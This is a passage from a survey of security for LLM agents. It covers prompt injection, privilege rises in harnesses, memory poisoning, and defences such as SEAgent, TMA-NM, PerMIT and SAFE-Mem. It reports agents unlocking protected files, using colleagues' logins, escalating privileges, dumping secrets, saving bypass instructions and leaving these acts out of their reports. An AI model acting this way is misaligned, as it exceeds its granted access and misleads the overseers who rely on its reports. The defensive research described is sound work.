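Checking argument values doesn't cover arguments that nobody anticipated. SEAgent, a framework by Ji and colleagues, mostly checks how information reached a tool rather than the argument values. Its policy language supports rules about arguments, but Ji and colleagues avoided them because attackers may manipulate the arguments.

Before SEAgent runs, someone labels the system's tools, agents and databases. A tool's labels record whether it acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. They also record whether its results are trustworthy and whether they are private. Agents and databases have simpler labels. During a task, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for each message, tool call and result, and checks the graph against its rules before a tool runs.

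Take a house with a web-search agent from an unknown maker and a trusted agent that controls the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, but it asks the door agent to open it. The graph then contains this path:

search agent → door agent → unlock tool

SEAgent blocks the call because one of its rules forbids any path from an unverified agent to a tool with more than low sensitivity. The rule is similar to Biba's invocation rule, but it applies to the whole path and lets untrusted agents request harmless actions.

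With four such rules, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, on InjecAgent, or on a version of InjecAgent that Ji and colleagues extended with poisoned databases. Without protection, 39.14 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. There is less evidence on confused deputies, because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for them and relied on the example of the door.

Ji and colleagues tested usefulness and attacks on different benchmarks. On 214 tasks from API-Bank, rewritten as single requests, SEAgent raised two false alarms. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms but also let anyone who can edit an article influence those actions. For tasks with several agents, they switched off the labels and rules, so the results don't show how often SEAgent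 would block legitimate cooperation.

A rule about routes can't separate good values from bad ones that follow the same route. In the homeowner's message, planted text replaced a relative's ID with a stranger's. SEAgent blocks both IDs if it labels messages as untrusted external content, and allows both if it labels them as trusted.

SEAgent also allows any call that matches no rule, whereas ScopeGate refuses it. Ji and colleagues assume that agents escalate only when an outsider prompts them, and SEAgent's default fits that assumption. But if an agent edits a setting on its own to avoid waiting, the edit may match none of the four rules. ScopeGate would refuse the edit unless its policy allowed it, whatever the agent's reason. However, SEAgent is easier to add to an agent whose useful calls nobody can list in advance.

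### The user's rights or the agent's own

An agent can act with the rights of the user who gave it the task, or it can have its own account. Borrowing the user's rights solves the salary problem, since the personnel database would deny the agent access just as it denies the user. But a developer usually has far more rights than any one task requires, so an agent that borrows them all to fix a spelling mistake could also delete the repository.

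An agent with its own account can have fewer rights than the developer, and the company can withdraw those rights without locking the developer out. The logs also show which actions were the agent's. But when several people share the agent, its account needs enough rights to serve all of them, so each user can ask it for something that only another user is allowed to have.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting an agent to the rights that everyone in the chain of requests has. For a user *U* and agents *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, the effective rights are

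*Priv*(*U*) ∩ *Priv*(*A*₁) ∩ … ∩ *Priv*(*A*ₙ).

If the user can read and delete code, and the agent can read code and salaries, the agent can only read code for that user. The arrangements compare as follows:

| Rights that apply | User asks for forbidden salaries | Stranger picks the user's payment method | Most that a misled agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's | Blocked | Possible | Anything the user can do |
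| The agent's own | Possible | Possible | Anything the agent can do |
| Only those they share | Blocked | Possible | Only what both can do |

Limiting a deputy to the rights it shares with its user is the safest default, but it would have broken Hardy's compiler. The compiler needed to write to the statistics file on every run, and customers had no right to do so. Companies use deputies partly because deputies can do things their users can't. For example, a developer may need the build system to publish a release without holding the deployment key themselves.

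For a job like that, the company can add one narrow exception to the shared rights by giving the release agent a tool that publishes only a version a reviewer has approved, and only to a registry the company has fixed in advance. The developer can ask for a release, but neither the developer's request nor instructions in a README can control what the tool publishes or where.

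## Keeping track of where prompts and memories came from

Some checks on tool calls depend on knowing where a value came from. AgentCap, for instance, rejects a payment's recipient if only untrusted text supports it, so it needs a record of which text supplied the name, which security engineers call provenance. An agent can easily lose this record, because the model summarises what it reads, saves the summary, retrieves it weeks later and hands it to other agents.

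### The instruction hierarchy

Role labels in a model's context already give it some information about where text came from. Model makers train models to rank system text above user text and user text above tool results, a ranking researchers call the instruction hierarchy. The ranking matters when two sources disagree. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes handling these conflicts from the simpler matter of being able to follow an instruction.

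*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with introducing the instruction hierarchy as a training objective in 2024. It argues that ordinary training data teaches much the same habit, because models in recorded conversations almost always obey the system prompt.

OpenAI included the ranking in its published rules for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, gives the order as platform, developer, user, tool. Models had to treat any instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information. A year later, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the list no longer included tools, and models were to ignore untrusted data by default.

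He and colleagues describe the current order of authority as root (OpenAI's fixed rules), system, developer and user. Tool outputs have no authority unless someone grants it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, which the model uses to settle conflicts. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, has a related ranking, but Anthropic says a higher rank doesn't decide every case.

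These documents describe the companies' goals. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect it.

Test results vary greatly with the number of levels. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time on two-level tests, such as keeping a system prompt secret from a user. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested thirteen models on conflicts among many levels. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7 per cent right, and GPT-5.4 got 39.4 per cent. Human checks of the benchmark suggest that a score of about 80 per cent was possible. Models released since that test in April 2026 may do better.

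A coding agent mostly needs to make the simpler distinction between the user and a tool result, and recent models are fairly good at it. In tests by He and colleagues, the harness correctly labelled the injected text as tool output. None of the three known kinds of prompt injection they tried achieved any of 13 harmful goals in Claude Code, Codex or Kimi, even with ten attempts each, but one kind achieved seven in Gemini CLI.

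### Origin level and presented level

All of this training relies on correct labels. A model has access only to a text's label, not to its source, and the harness assigns the labels again each time it builds a context.

He and colleagues give each piece of text *c* two levels on a three-step scale: tool, user and system, from lowest to highest. (System here includes anything the harness places above ordinary user messages.) The origin level *P*(*c*) is the level at which the text first entered the agent's context, and it never changes. The presented level *P*ₕₐᵣ(*c*) is the level that the harness gives the text in a later context. The text's trust level has risen if

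*P*ₕₐᵣ(*c*) > *P*(*c*).

When an agent opens a README with its file-reading tool, the text's origin level is "tool". If the harness later puts a sentence from the README into a user message, the sentence's presented level is "user", which gives it authority that nobody granted. A model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will then obey the sentence, so better training on the hierarchy doesn't help.

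In tests on six coding harnesses, attacks that relied on such a rise in privilege or trust achieved all 13 harmful goals on every harness. Three of the harnesses offer automatic review, and the attacks achieved every goal there even with review turned on. The reviewing model uses the same labels to work out what the user has authorised, so it can correctly judge an action risky and still approve it because the transcript appears to contain the user's request.

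The definition bases a text's origin level on how the text enters the agent rather than on who wrote it. Codex loads a project's AGENTS.md file as user text, while Kimi and OpenCode load it as system text. If the file came with a stranger's repository, its origin level is still user or system, so the definition doesn't count this as a rise in level. Bouras and colleagues, who judge trust by source, would count the file as untrusted. A harness therefore has to assign the right label when text first enters, as well as preserve that label afterward.

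### Delegated tasks, standing goals and schedules

Several ordinary features move text from one context to another. A standing goal, for example, is an objective that the harness repeats to the agent until the agent completes or abandons it.

| Feature | Text that the harness carries over | How it can present the text later |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated task | Instructions that the main agent wrote | A user's message to the subagent |
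| Standing goal | The wording of the goal | A user's message in later turns |
| Scheduled task | A prompt saved for a set time | A user's message when the time comes |

It is often right to label a saved prompt as coming from the user, because a developer who schedules a nightly test run wants the agent to treat that prompt as a request. But in many harnesses the agent can also create goals and schedules, and it may take their wording from something it read. When the prompt returns, nothing in it shows whether the idea came from the developer or a README.

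Delegation is harder to handle because the main agent nearly always writes the task itself. He et al. assign no level to a model's own output, so their scale gives a delegated task an origin level only if the text copies something the agent read. The harness gives the task the same label whether it faithfully conveys part of the developer's request or repeats a line from a web page.

Harnesses differ in how they handle the text of goals and scheduled tasks. In Qwen Code, only the user can create a goal. The harness reminds the agent only that one exists, and the agent has to fetch the wording with a tool call. Claude Code leaves a scheduled task's text out of what its reviewing model sees, and Codex does the same with goals. The reviewer then can't mistake the text for the user's approval, but it also can't see why the agent is acting.

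### Summaries that outlive their source's label

Memory is harder to label than delegation, because the agent usually rewrites what it saves. A harness that looked for sentences copied from a web page might find none in the agent's notes, even if every idea in them came from that page.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) describes a failure it calls authority collapse, which happens when an agent turns a session's transcript into lasting notes (consolidation). The notes keep a claim but lose the information about its source that should limit its use. For example, they record someone else's report as a fact about the user, or the agent's own suggestion as a standing instruction. A source's authority also depends on how the information is used. A calendar tool can show that Tuesday at ten is free, but not that the user wants a meeting then.

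A filter for suspicious wording is little help once this has happened. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the original command may be gone, leaving what looks like a procedure the user has already confirmed. The paper proposes limiting the memory's authority to that of the observation it came from.

*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) demonstrates this problem using Mem0, a memory store for agents. Mem0 turned an unverified remark that a colleague had become an administrator into a dated, official-looking record. An agent that consulted the record then granted that colleague every request an administrator could make. A standard measure for marking such memories as unverified did not reliably prevent this. The paper recommends that memory stores preserve the original phrasing of claims, because neither the agent nor a developer can recognise hearsay once the store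 has rewritten it as fact.

### False approvals with no attacker

An agent can invent an approval without anyone trying to deceive it. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called EAL-Bench. One model reads an organisation's messages over several sessions and maintains a memory of who may do what. A second model sees only that memory and decides whether to carry out a request. Ordinary code keeps the correct permissions in a hidden ledger.

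In one case, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, an accounting record lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The record has no authority over spending, but the memory-writing model adds refreshments to the buyer's permission. When the buyer asks for refreshments, the second model orders them.

If *A*(*x*) is 1 when the ledger permits action *x*, and *A*ₘ(*x*) is 1 when the memory appears to permit it, a false approval exists when

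*A*(*x*) = 0 and *A*ₘ(*x*) = 1.

Seven models wrote memories, and they recorded false approvals for up to 45.4 per cent of the unauthorised requests. When a memory contained a false approval, the second model acted on it in 99.0 per cent of trials. The second model was obeying the permissions it could see. When Cerruti and colleagues replaced the faulty memory with a correct one and changed nothing else, it took the forbidden action in 1 of 390 trials.

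The largest difference came from how the writer kept its memory up to date. These are the shares of unauthorised requests that the second model carried out, with memories in a structured format:

| How the writer kept its memory | Procurement | Cybersecurity | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it once from the full history | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Updated the old memory after each session | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% |
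| Updated it, and rebuilt it from the full history every three sessions | 5.6% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Updated it, with an instruction to record only approved permissions | 8.5% | 20.4% | 11.8% |

A writer that only updates never sees the original messages again, so it carries every mistake forward. In procurement and finance, writers mostly mistook a restated permission for a changed one. In cybersecurity, they mostly failed to save legitimate changes, which left old permissions in force. The extra instruction made that failure more common, and the researchers couldn't establish why.

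Rebuilding looks like the best remedy in the table, though it used up to three times as much input and its benefit can be brief. In one procurement test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5 per cent when the rebuild came after the misleading messages, but 48.1 per cent when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

The agent's own records can mislead it too. When Cerruti and colleagues fed a log of the second model's decisions back to the writers, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only the log, compared with 4 in a control run. More often, though, the log kept legitimate requests from being carried out. After three rounds, the share of legitimate requests that the second model carried out was 14.3 percentage points lower than in the control.

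Checking sources reduces unauthorised actions, but it can also block many legitimate ones. One filter kept a permission only if every source cited for it had the right to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5 to 7.3 per cent, but legitimate actions also fell, from 93.1 to 53.2 per cent, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague without that right. Some false approvals survived because the right person had granted something different from what the memory recorded.

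The organisations in EAL-Bench are invented, so real rates may differ. There is at least one real case of the same general kind, from February 2026, in which an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting when the harness condensed a long context. The agent deleted more than two hundred messages it was only supposed to review.

### The lowest level among a memory's inputs

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi et al., 2026) proposes that the harness label every piece of memory with its owner, the tasks that may use it, its sources and its authority. It applies the low-water mark to individual memories, so a memory gets the lowest authority among its inputs. The model counts as an input with the lowest authority level, called Evidence, because injected text can steer what it writes. Everything the model writes therefore remains Evidence until the owner approves it, and the model may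 read Evidence but not act on it.

In one example, a forged invoice with a new bank account goes through four checks. When the agent fetches the invoice, the harness labels it Evidence. When the agent saves a summary, the harness labels that Evidence too and lists the invoice as its source. If the owner discovers the forgery and revokes the invoice, its revocation counter goes from 0 to 1. The summary still carries the old count, so the harness stops trusting the summary's label when the agent next retrieves it. If the agent tries to pay, the harness traces the account number to the invoice and refuses the payment unless the owner approves.

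The last check depends on tracing each value to its source, and on someone having marked which arguments of each tool need checking. Hu and colleagues think the main remaining risk is that an argument is wrongly marked as safe. They have not built ClawMMU yet, so it has no test results.

Its weak point could be the number of approvals it requires. A note that an agent wrote entirely from the developer's words would still be Evidence. The owner can grant some permissions in advance, but these apply only if nothing untrusted has entered the context from which the agent proposed the action. A coding agent that has opened a README would rarely meet that condition.

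### Two independent sources

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes TMA-NM, which offers another way for a value to gain authority. The harness labels each memory by the channel that delivered it: the user, a trusted tool, the agent or an untrusted outside source. Summarising an untrusted page or passing it through a trusted tool doesn't change its label.

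Suppose an untrusted memory leads the agent to propose paying a certain account. TMA-NM allows the payment if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the account. Otherwise, the user has to give a single-use authorisation for that particular payment. Confirmation from untrusted websites doesn't count, even if five of them agree. A company's supplier register and a bank's confirmation service would be enough if they had separate administrators and drew on separate data.

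Louck tested this with eight models. Undefended agents carried out 84 per cent of the direct attacks and 68 per cent of those that disguised their source. With TMA-NM, no attack succeeded. Every legitimate action with two confirmations went through, and the others needed the user's approval. In another test, with Mem0, attacks succeeded half the time without TMA-NM and never with it.

These results depend on the initial labels being correct and the sources being independent. When Louck gave the attacker control of one trusted source, attacks still failed. With control of two independent sources, 67 per cent of attacks succeeded, but requiring a third confirmation stopped them again. Louck also used a program to check the rule in every state of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and extended the result to larger systems partly by hand. The guarantee covers only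 consequential actions, so a poisoned memory can still slant what the agent tells the user.

### Only what the user typed or confirmed

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It treats only what the user typed and the exact values that someone has confirmed at a gate as trusted. Even a reliable tool's output starts out untrusted.

PerMIT divides the work between two models. One can read untrusted memory but has no tools. The other plans and calls tools but sees untrusted memory only as references that hide the contents. Before the planning model can read the contents or send them to a tool, the gate displays them with their source and waits for a decision.

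Jiang and colleagues proved two properties of this design and checked the core of both proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. One is that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or an exact value that the user confirmed for that tool. The other compares two runs, *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂, with the same typed input and the same random choices but different untrusted memories. If DT is everything the gate displays and every decision made there, and Beh is what the planning model does, then

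DT(*ρ*₁) = DT(*ρ*₂) ⟹ Beh(*ρ*₁) = Beh(*ρ*₂).

Hidden memory can therefore influence the planning model only through something that appeared at the gate. The proofs assume that the harness labels sources correctly, never alters stored items and displays them faithfully. The guarantee about tool arguments also assumes that whoever approves a value means to authorise it for that tool. A careless user or a model acting as the approver can break that assumption.

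On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of dormant attacks on memory, 80 per cent of attacks succeeded against one undefended model in two of the memory set-ups. With PerMIT and a language model as the gate, no attack succeeded against any of the four models tested. But only 0 to 10 per cent of attacks succeeded even when the gate approved everything, so the verifiers had few attacks left to catch. The results support separating the two models much more than they support the verifiers' judgement.

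An approval in PerMIT also remains valid after its first use. It covers a value and a tool, but not the task, the date or the other arguments, so a bank account that the user approved for a small refund could later receive a large payment. TMA-NM's single-use authorisation prevents this but requires more approval prompts.

### One memory with different permitted uses

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, ran an outside test of TMA-NM alongside their own system. They used MPBench, a benchmark of poisoned and harmless memories, with four models:

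| Defence | Attacks that influenced the answer | Requested memories recalled | Mere suggestions not taken as facts about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9–49.8% | 71.5–79.5% | 35.1–45.8% |
| TMA-NM | 0.5–2.7% | 2.0–9.6% | 94.7–98.7% |
| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2% | 83.1–86.3% | 48.4–51.4% |

TMA-NM stopped nearly all the attacks but also made the agent forget almost everything that users had asked it to remember. People usually ask an agent to remember something while it is looking at outside material, and TMA-NM, as Li and colleagues configured it, withheld any memory derived from such material. Louck's perfect score for usefulness is consistent with this result because it measured whether confirmed actions went through. Li and colleagues were testing a rival system and chose a strict reading of its rules, but a looser reading that checked only security-relevant values let 39.4 per cent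 of attacks influence the answer.

SAFE-Mem gives each claim a kind. From weakest to strongest, the kinds are description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. The source sets a ceiling: a web page can only support a description of what it said, while the user's own words can support anything up to a permission. If κ(*c*) is the kind of claim *c* and α(*c*) is the ceiling, the claim counts as

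λ(*c*) = min(κ(*c*), α(*c*)).

The system then works out what kind of claim a request needs. A web page that recommends a package registry can help answer "What did that page recommend?", which needs only a description, but not "Which registry do we use?", which needs at least a fact about the project. For any use stronger than a description, the claim must also come from someone with authority over the person concerned, so one user's statements can't become another user's preferences.

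SAFE-Mem limits the retrieval of poisoned memories rather than trying to keep them out of storage. With GPT-5.6-terra, it stored the injected memory in 38.0 per cent of attack cases but retrieved it for the targeted request in only 1.1 per cent. Rewriting the attacks to target its rules raised their success by at most 1.4 percentage points.

Unlike ClawMMU's minimum rule, SAFE-Mem depends on a model to judge what each request needs. In a check against human labels, the model correctly separated descriptions from stronger uses on 94.0 per cent of requests. The last column of the table shows that the agent still presented about half of the harmless but unconfirmed suggestions as facts about the user. And if a page persuades the user to say "remember that", the resulting memory carries the user's authority.

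### A web note a week later

Suppose the developer in the running example asks the coding agent to fix a failed installation. The agent finds a web page that recommends downloading packages from a different registry. The advice may be honest or planted, and the harness can't tell which. The table gives the level of the advice at each step:

| Step | Careless harness | Careful harness |
|---|---|---|
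| The agent reads the page | Tool | Tool |
| It summarises the advice | No label | Tool, with the page listed as the source |
| It saves the summary | No label, in the agent's ordinary notes | Tool, with the source attached |
| It recalls the summary a week later | User, alongside the developer's standing instructions | Tool, after a check that nobody has revoked the page |
| It passes the advice to a subagent | User, as part of the task | Tool, separate from the developer's request |
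| The subagent proposes an installation | User, so the registry looks like the developer's choice | Tool, so the harness asks the developer about the registry |

The origin level stays at "tool" throughout. Under the careless harness, the presented level rises when the agent recalls its notes, before it delegates to the subagent. Delegation then removes the remaining clue to the origin. The subagent never sees the notes, so it has no reason to suspect that its task came from anywhere but the developer.

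The careful harness attaches a label to each saved entry instead of giving the whole notes file the developer's authority. That lets the agent keep advice from the web without raising its trust level. If the advice was legitimate, the developer has to answer one extra question. TMA-NM would remove that question if two independent trusted sources confirmed the registry.

Delegation is still difficult, even for the careful harness. The main agent writes the subagent's task after reading the old note, so under ClawMMU's rule the whole task has the lowest level, including the parts that accurately repeat the developer's request. The harness can copy the developer's original words into the subagent's context at user level and supply the main agent's instructions as information. But the developer asked for a working project, and the subagent's part may be only to install one package. The subagent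 has to learn this from the main agent's instructions, which the web page may have influenced, so the harness still needs to check the registry before the installation runs.

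## Agents that widen their own access without an attacker

Correct labels keep the agent from mistaking a web page for the developer's request, but they don't help when the agent has read only the developer's request. Suppose the developer asks the coding agent to rename a function across the project, and one of the files that use it is read-only. The agent can report this and wait, or it can make the file writable to finish the job, even though nobody has deceived it.

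### When a file is locked

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 for overeagerness. They use the term for actions that serve the user's goal but go beyond what a reasonable user would expect.

Models increasingly recognise artificial tests and change their behaviour, so Lim and Neo started from 100 real coding sessions. They stopped each session partway and had another model continue it by simulating both the user and the responses to the agent's tool calls. A judge model rated the continuations about as realistic as the original sessions. In 900 runs, no tested model said it was in a test, though models showed some suspicion in five.

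In the main scenario, the user and the agent plan a change that requires editing one particular file. The user tells the agent to go ahead, and the write fails because the file is read-only. Lim and Neo ran this scenario and two others 100 times with each model, then repeated the first with a written rule in the project's instructions against editing or unlocking read-only files:

| Situation | What the judge counted | Runs in 100, by model |
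|---|---|---|
| A file the task requires is read-only | Getting around the protection | 87 to 94 |
| The same, with a written rule against it | Getting around the protection | 0, 0 and 13 |
| The agent's login fails and a colleague's is within reach | Using the colleague's login | 1 to 6 |
| The user only asks questions | Changing files | 6 to 31 |

The judge treated the agent as authorised only if the user knew it was removing a protection and had agreed to that. A user who said "go ahead" before anyone noticed the lock had approved the edit but not the unlocking. The agent could investigate why the write had failed, draft the change elsewhere and label it as a draft, or ask the user to unlock the file. Unauthorised attempts to remove the protection counted as violations even if they failed, the lock looked like a mistake, or the agent admitted them afterwards.

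By this standard, nearly every run without the written rule overstepped, but usually only slightly. A second judge rated the locked-file runs for overeagerness on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was about 1.8 for each model. An error message alone is also ambiguous, since files sometimes become read-only by accident. Lim and Neo added the written rule for this reason.

With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer bypassed the lock in any run, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 runs. In one of those, it called the rule "a hard constraint from the project" and then looked for ways around it, so a misunderstanding can't explain that run.

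The rate for the colleague's login may be too low because in some runs the agent never came across the login. All the rates measure attempts in a simulated computer, and the judges were language models. A human annotator checked ten of the locked-file verdicts, reached a decision on eight, and agreed with the judge on all eight.

### Responses to ordinary errors

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) simulated seven everyday errors, including missing files, web pages that don't load and files the agent lacks permission to read. They call unsafe behaviour in response to such an error an accidental meltdown. Of 2,000 runs with an error, 64.9 per cent contained at least one meltdown of medium or high severity. In 406 successful runs of the same tasks without an error, the same method found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity, so it wasn't simply flagging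 normal behaviour.

Jha and colleagues sorted the behaviours into 13 classes, two of which concern an agent's own access. Privilege escalation means using higher privileges to reach a protected resource, or trying or planning to do so. Access-control mutation means changing, or trying to change, who may read or write the resource. They put cases where the agent only advised the user to loosen a permission in a separate class.

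With GPT-5 as the model, both classes appeared only in the two scenarios where the agent lacked permission to read a file. Each harness ran those scenarios 36 times:

| Harness | Privilege escalation | Access-control mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 30 | 10 |
| Codex | 17 | 0 |
| Claw Code | 11 | 0 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | 8 | 3 |

The model was the same throughout, so the harness had a large effect on how often an agent sought more access. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason generally increased privilege escalation.

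These counts use a looser definition of "unauthorised" than Lim and Neo's. The user had asked for the contents of that file, and the test machines left higher privileges open to the agent. A developer who had set up a computer that way might not object to the agent using them. But in some runs the agent went well beyond the request. In one, the user asked for a single value, and the agent used its higher privileges to print all the secrets in its environment, including the researchers' OpenAI key.

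### How often agents disclosed it

Across all models and harnesses, agents mentioned only 51.1 per cent of their medium- and high-severity behaviours in their final reports. Excluding plans and failed attempts raises the share only to 59.0 per cent. These figures cover all 13 classes of behaviour, so the rate for permission changes alone may differ. The harness also affected reporting. With GPT-5, agents reported 86.2 per cent in Codex and 54.3 per cent in Magentic-One.

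In a smaller trial of 80 runs, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 did not disclose 32 per cent of such behaviours. The 40 runs with a standing goal produced 52 of them, compared with 39 in the other 40 runs. In one run, the agent hit a network block, stopped, and noted the block in its memory. Prompted by the standing goal, it then bypassed the block and saved instructions for doing so in the same memory, where a later session could find them. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions.

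A user can also miss a change that the agent announces. In one of Lim and Neo's runs, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly recognized that a file was deliberately protected, described removing the protection as routine repair, and continued for another sixty messages without asking the user or locking the file again. Anyone skimming that log would probably have thought the agent was fixing a fault. Having the harness record permission changes is safer than relying on the agent's summary.

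### Why the agent's level doesn't fall

Biba's low-water mark does not prevent this behaviour, because an agent's level falls only when it reads something less trusted, regardless of how it reacts to a refusal. An agent that has worked only from the developer's request and reviewed code therefore keeps its original write access when it reaches the locked file. SEAgent has a similar gap, because Ji and colleagues assumed that only outsiders cause escalation.

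The damage this allows depends on the agent's starting level. In the running example, the agent starts at level 2 and the permission settings are at level 3, so the writing rule already protects the settings. But Biba based a subject's level partly on how much the organisation trusts the subject's user, and the developer is entitled to change the settings. A harness that applied this directly would start the agent at level 3 and let it rewrite its own permissions as long as it read nothing suspicious. Even at level 2, the agent can rewrite its saved notes and the developer's standing instructions.

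### A fixed ceiling

The obvious reply is to stop deriving the agent's highest level from its user. The harness instead sets a ceiling *c* below every file on the closed list *C* of the agent's control files:

*c* < min {*i*(*k*) : *k* in *C*}.

The agent starts at level *c* or lower. Reading untrusted text can lower its level, but reading trusted text can never raise it above *c*. The rule applies whatever the agent's reason for wanting to change a setting. Read-only mounts and managed settings are two ways to enforce it.

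In the running example, the saved notes and standing instructions are control files at level 2, so the ceiling has to be 1. The agent can still read the developer's request and edit the source code, but it can no longer save notes. The developer can restore that ability by moving the notes to level 1, as long as the harness then loads them as information rather than instructions.

The ceiling wouldn't have changed Lim and Neo's main result, because their locked files were mostly ordinary project files, which an agent at level 1 may edit. A read-only mark is usually a discretionary control, meaning that the file's owner can remove it, and an agent running under the developer's account has the owner's rights. An integrity level is a mandatory control, which a subject can't change even on files it owns. To keep the agent from editing a source file, someone has to rank that file above the ceiling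 or run the agent under an account that can't change the read-only mark.

The ceiling doesn't cover a colleague's login either. The agent breaks no integrity rule by reading the file that contains the login, and the service that receives it treats the agent as the colleague. The company has to keep such secrets where the agent can't read them. It also has to remove any administrator rights the agent could obtain, as it could on Jha and colleagues' test machines. Otherwise, only the harness will enforce the ceiling.

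Even a complete list of control files does not protect a system if the software enforcing the ceiling has a flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in the company's internal evaluations gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, though no human had directed them to. Kovacs reported in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (2026) that agents also raised their privileges on the company's machines by exploiting a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

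On an ordinary Linux machine, the kernel enforces file permissions and read-only mounts, so a limit on an agent's privilege depends on it. The kernel is far too large to meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be fully checkable. A second, separate barrier helps more than a stricter rule on the same machine. OpenAI has since added network controls meant to prevent a single compromised workload from reaching the internet or other internal networks on its own.

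### Training a model to stop

A different approach is to train models not to try to get around a refusal. A model trained that way would leave the locked file alone even if that left the function half renamed. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft made public on 14 September 2026, sets out limits on the behaviour of Microsoft's in-house models, as Gibson reported in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026). The draft reflects growing concern in the industry about keeping future AI under human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

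It's too early to tell whether Microsoft's code of conduct works. The company was still asking for feedback on it, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026).

OpenAI's experience suggests why a model might need to learn to stop when it can't complete a task. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, yet the agents rarely gave up. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another while breaking into other systems. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also developing exercises that train agents to stay within their original permissions after finding exposed credentials.

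The best evidence for this view is Lim and Neo's written rule, which ended the behaviour in two models without any change to the software around them. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in that evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt. Both results came without new training and indicate that current models can hold back when the context makes the limits clear. But neither measure was completely effective, since Kimi K3 broke Lim and Neo's rule 13 times in 100 and a hundredfold reduction does not eliminate the tendency in OpenAI's models.

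Training and a fixed ceiling cover different cases:

| Situation | Model trained to stop and ask | Fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts to loosen its own settings | Usually stops | Blocks the write |
| Planted text claims that the developer approved the change | May believe it | Blocks the write |
| An ordinary source file is read-only | Can stop, though nobody has ranked the file | Allows the edit |
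| A colleague's login is within reach | Can leave it alone | Doesn't apply |
| The enforcing software has a flaw | May not exploit it | Fails |

For the agent's own control files, the ceiling is the better protection, because a single successful write could remove the checks on everything the agent does afterwards. Training matters most for the limits that nobody wrote down, but a model trained to stop at every error would be tiresome to work with. Cruder ways of making an agent stop are worse. Jha and colleagues calculated that ending every run after three steps would have prevented 69.8 per cent of the meltdowns but also cut short about half of the successful runs without errors.

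A ceiling gives a company another reason to want a model that can stop. Each blocked write looks to the agent like another error, and errors triggered the behaviour in both studies. An agent that can't change its settings may look for another route, and eventually one may exist. The harness can reduce that risk by returning an error message that names the rule and includes instructions for asking the developer for an exception, rather than just "permission denied". Lim and Neo tested a rule in the project's instructions, but the same information would probably help in an error message too.

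## Where trust levels fail for instructions in ordinary language

A fixed ceiling protects an agent's settings regardless of what the agent has read. For the agent's other actions, a harness has to rely on trust labels. These labels depend on four assumptions that hold fairly well for ordinary programs: that a system can tell which inputs shaped an output, that data are distinct from instructions, that attackers do harm by issuing commands, and that a single ranking determines whose instructions to follow. All four fail for an agent that works in ordinary language, though engineers have at least a partial solution to each.

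### Label creep

A language model processes everything in its context together, so we can't be certain which inputs affected its output, as we can with a spreadsheet total that depends only on the two cells being added. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating the flows inside a model as an open research problem. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, add that measuring how much each input mattered usually requires inspecting the model's internals, which most commercial services don't allow. A cautious harness therefore assumes that every input affected the output and applies the low-water mark.

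The result is label creep. Once the coding agent has read the README, even a commit message that repeats the developer's own words gets the README's trust level. Soon nearly every output has the same label, so the harness can no longer use it to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones.

### Keeping untrusted text from the planner

The usual remedy is to stop untrusted text from reaching the model that makes the decisions. In 2023, Simon Willison described a two-model pattern that does this. A planning model reads the user's request and calls tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, but has no tools and can only return an answer. The harness stores the answer under a name, and the planning model uses that name without seeing the answer. ELBA's sealed answers and PerMIT's references work much the same way.

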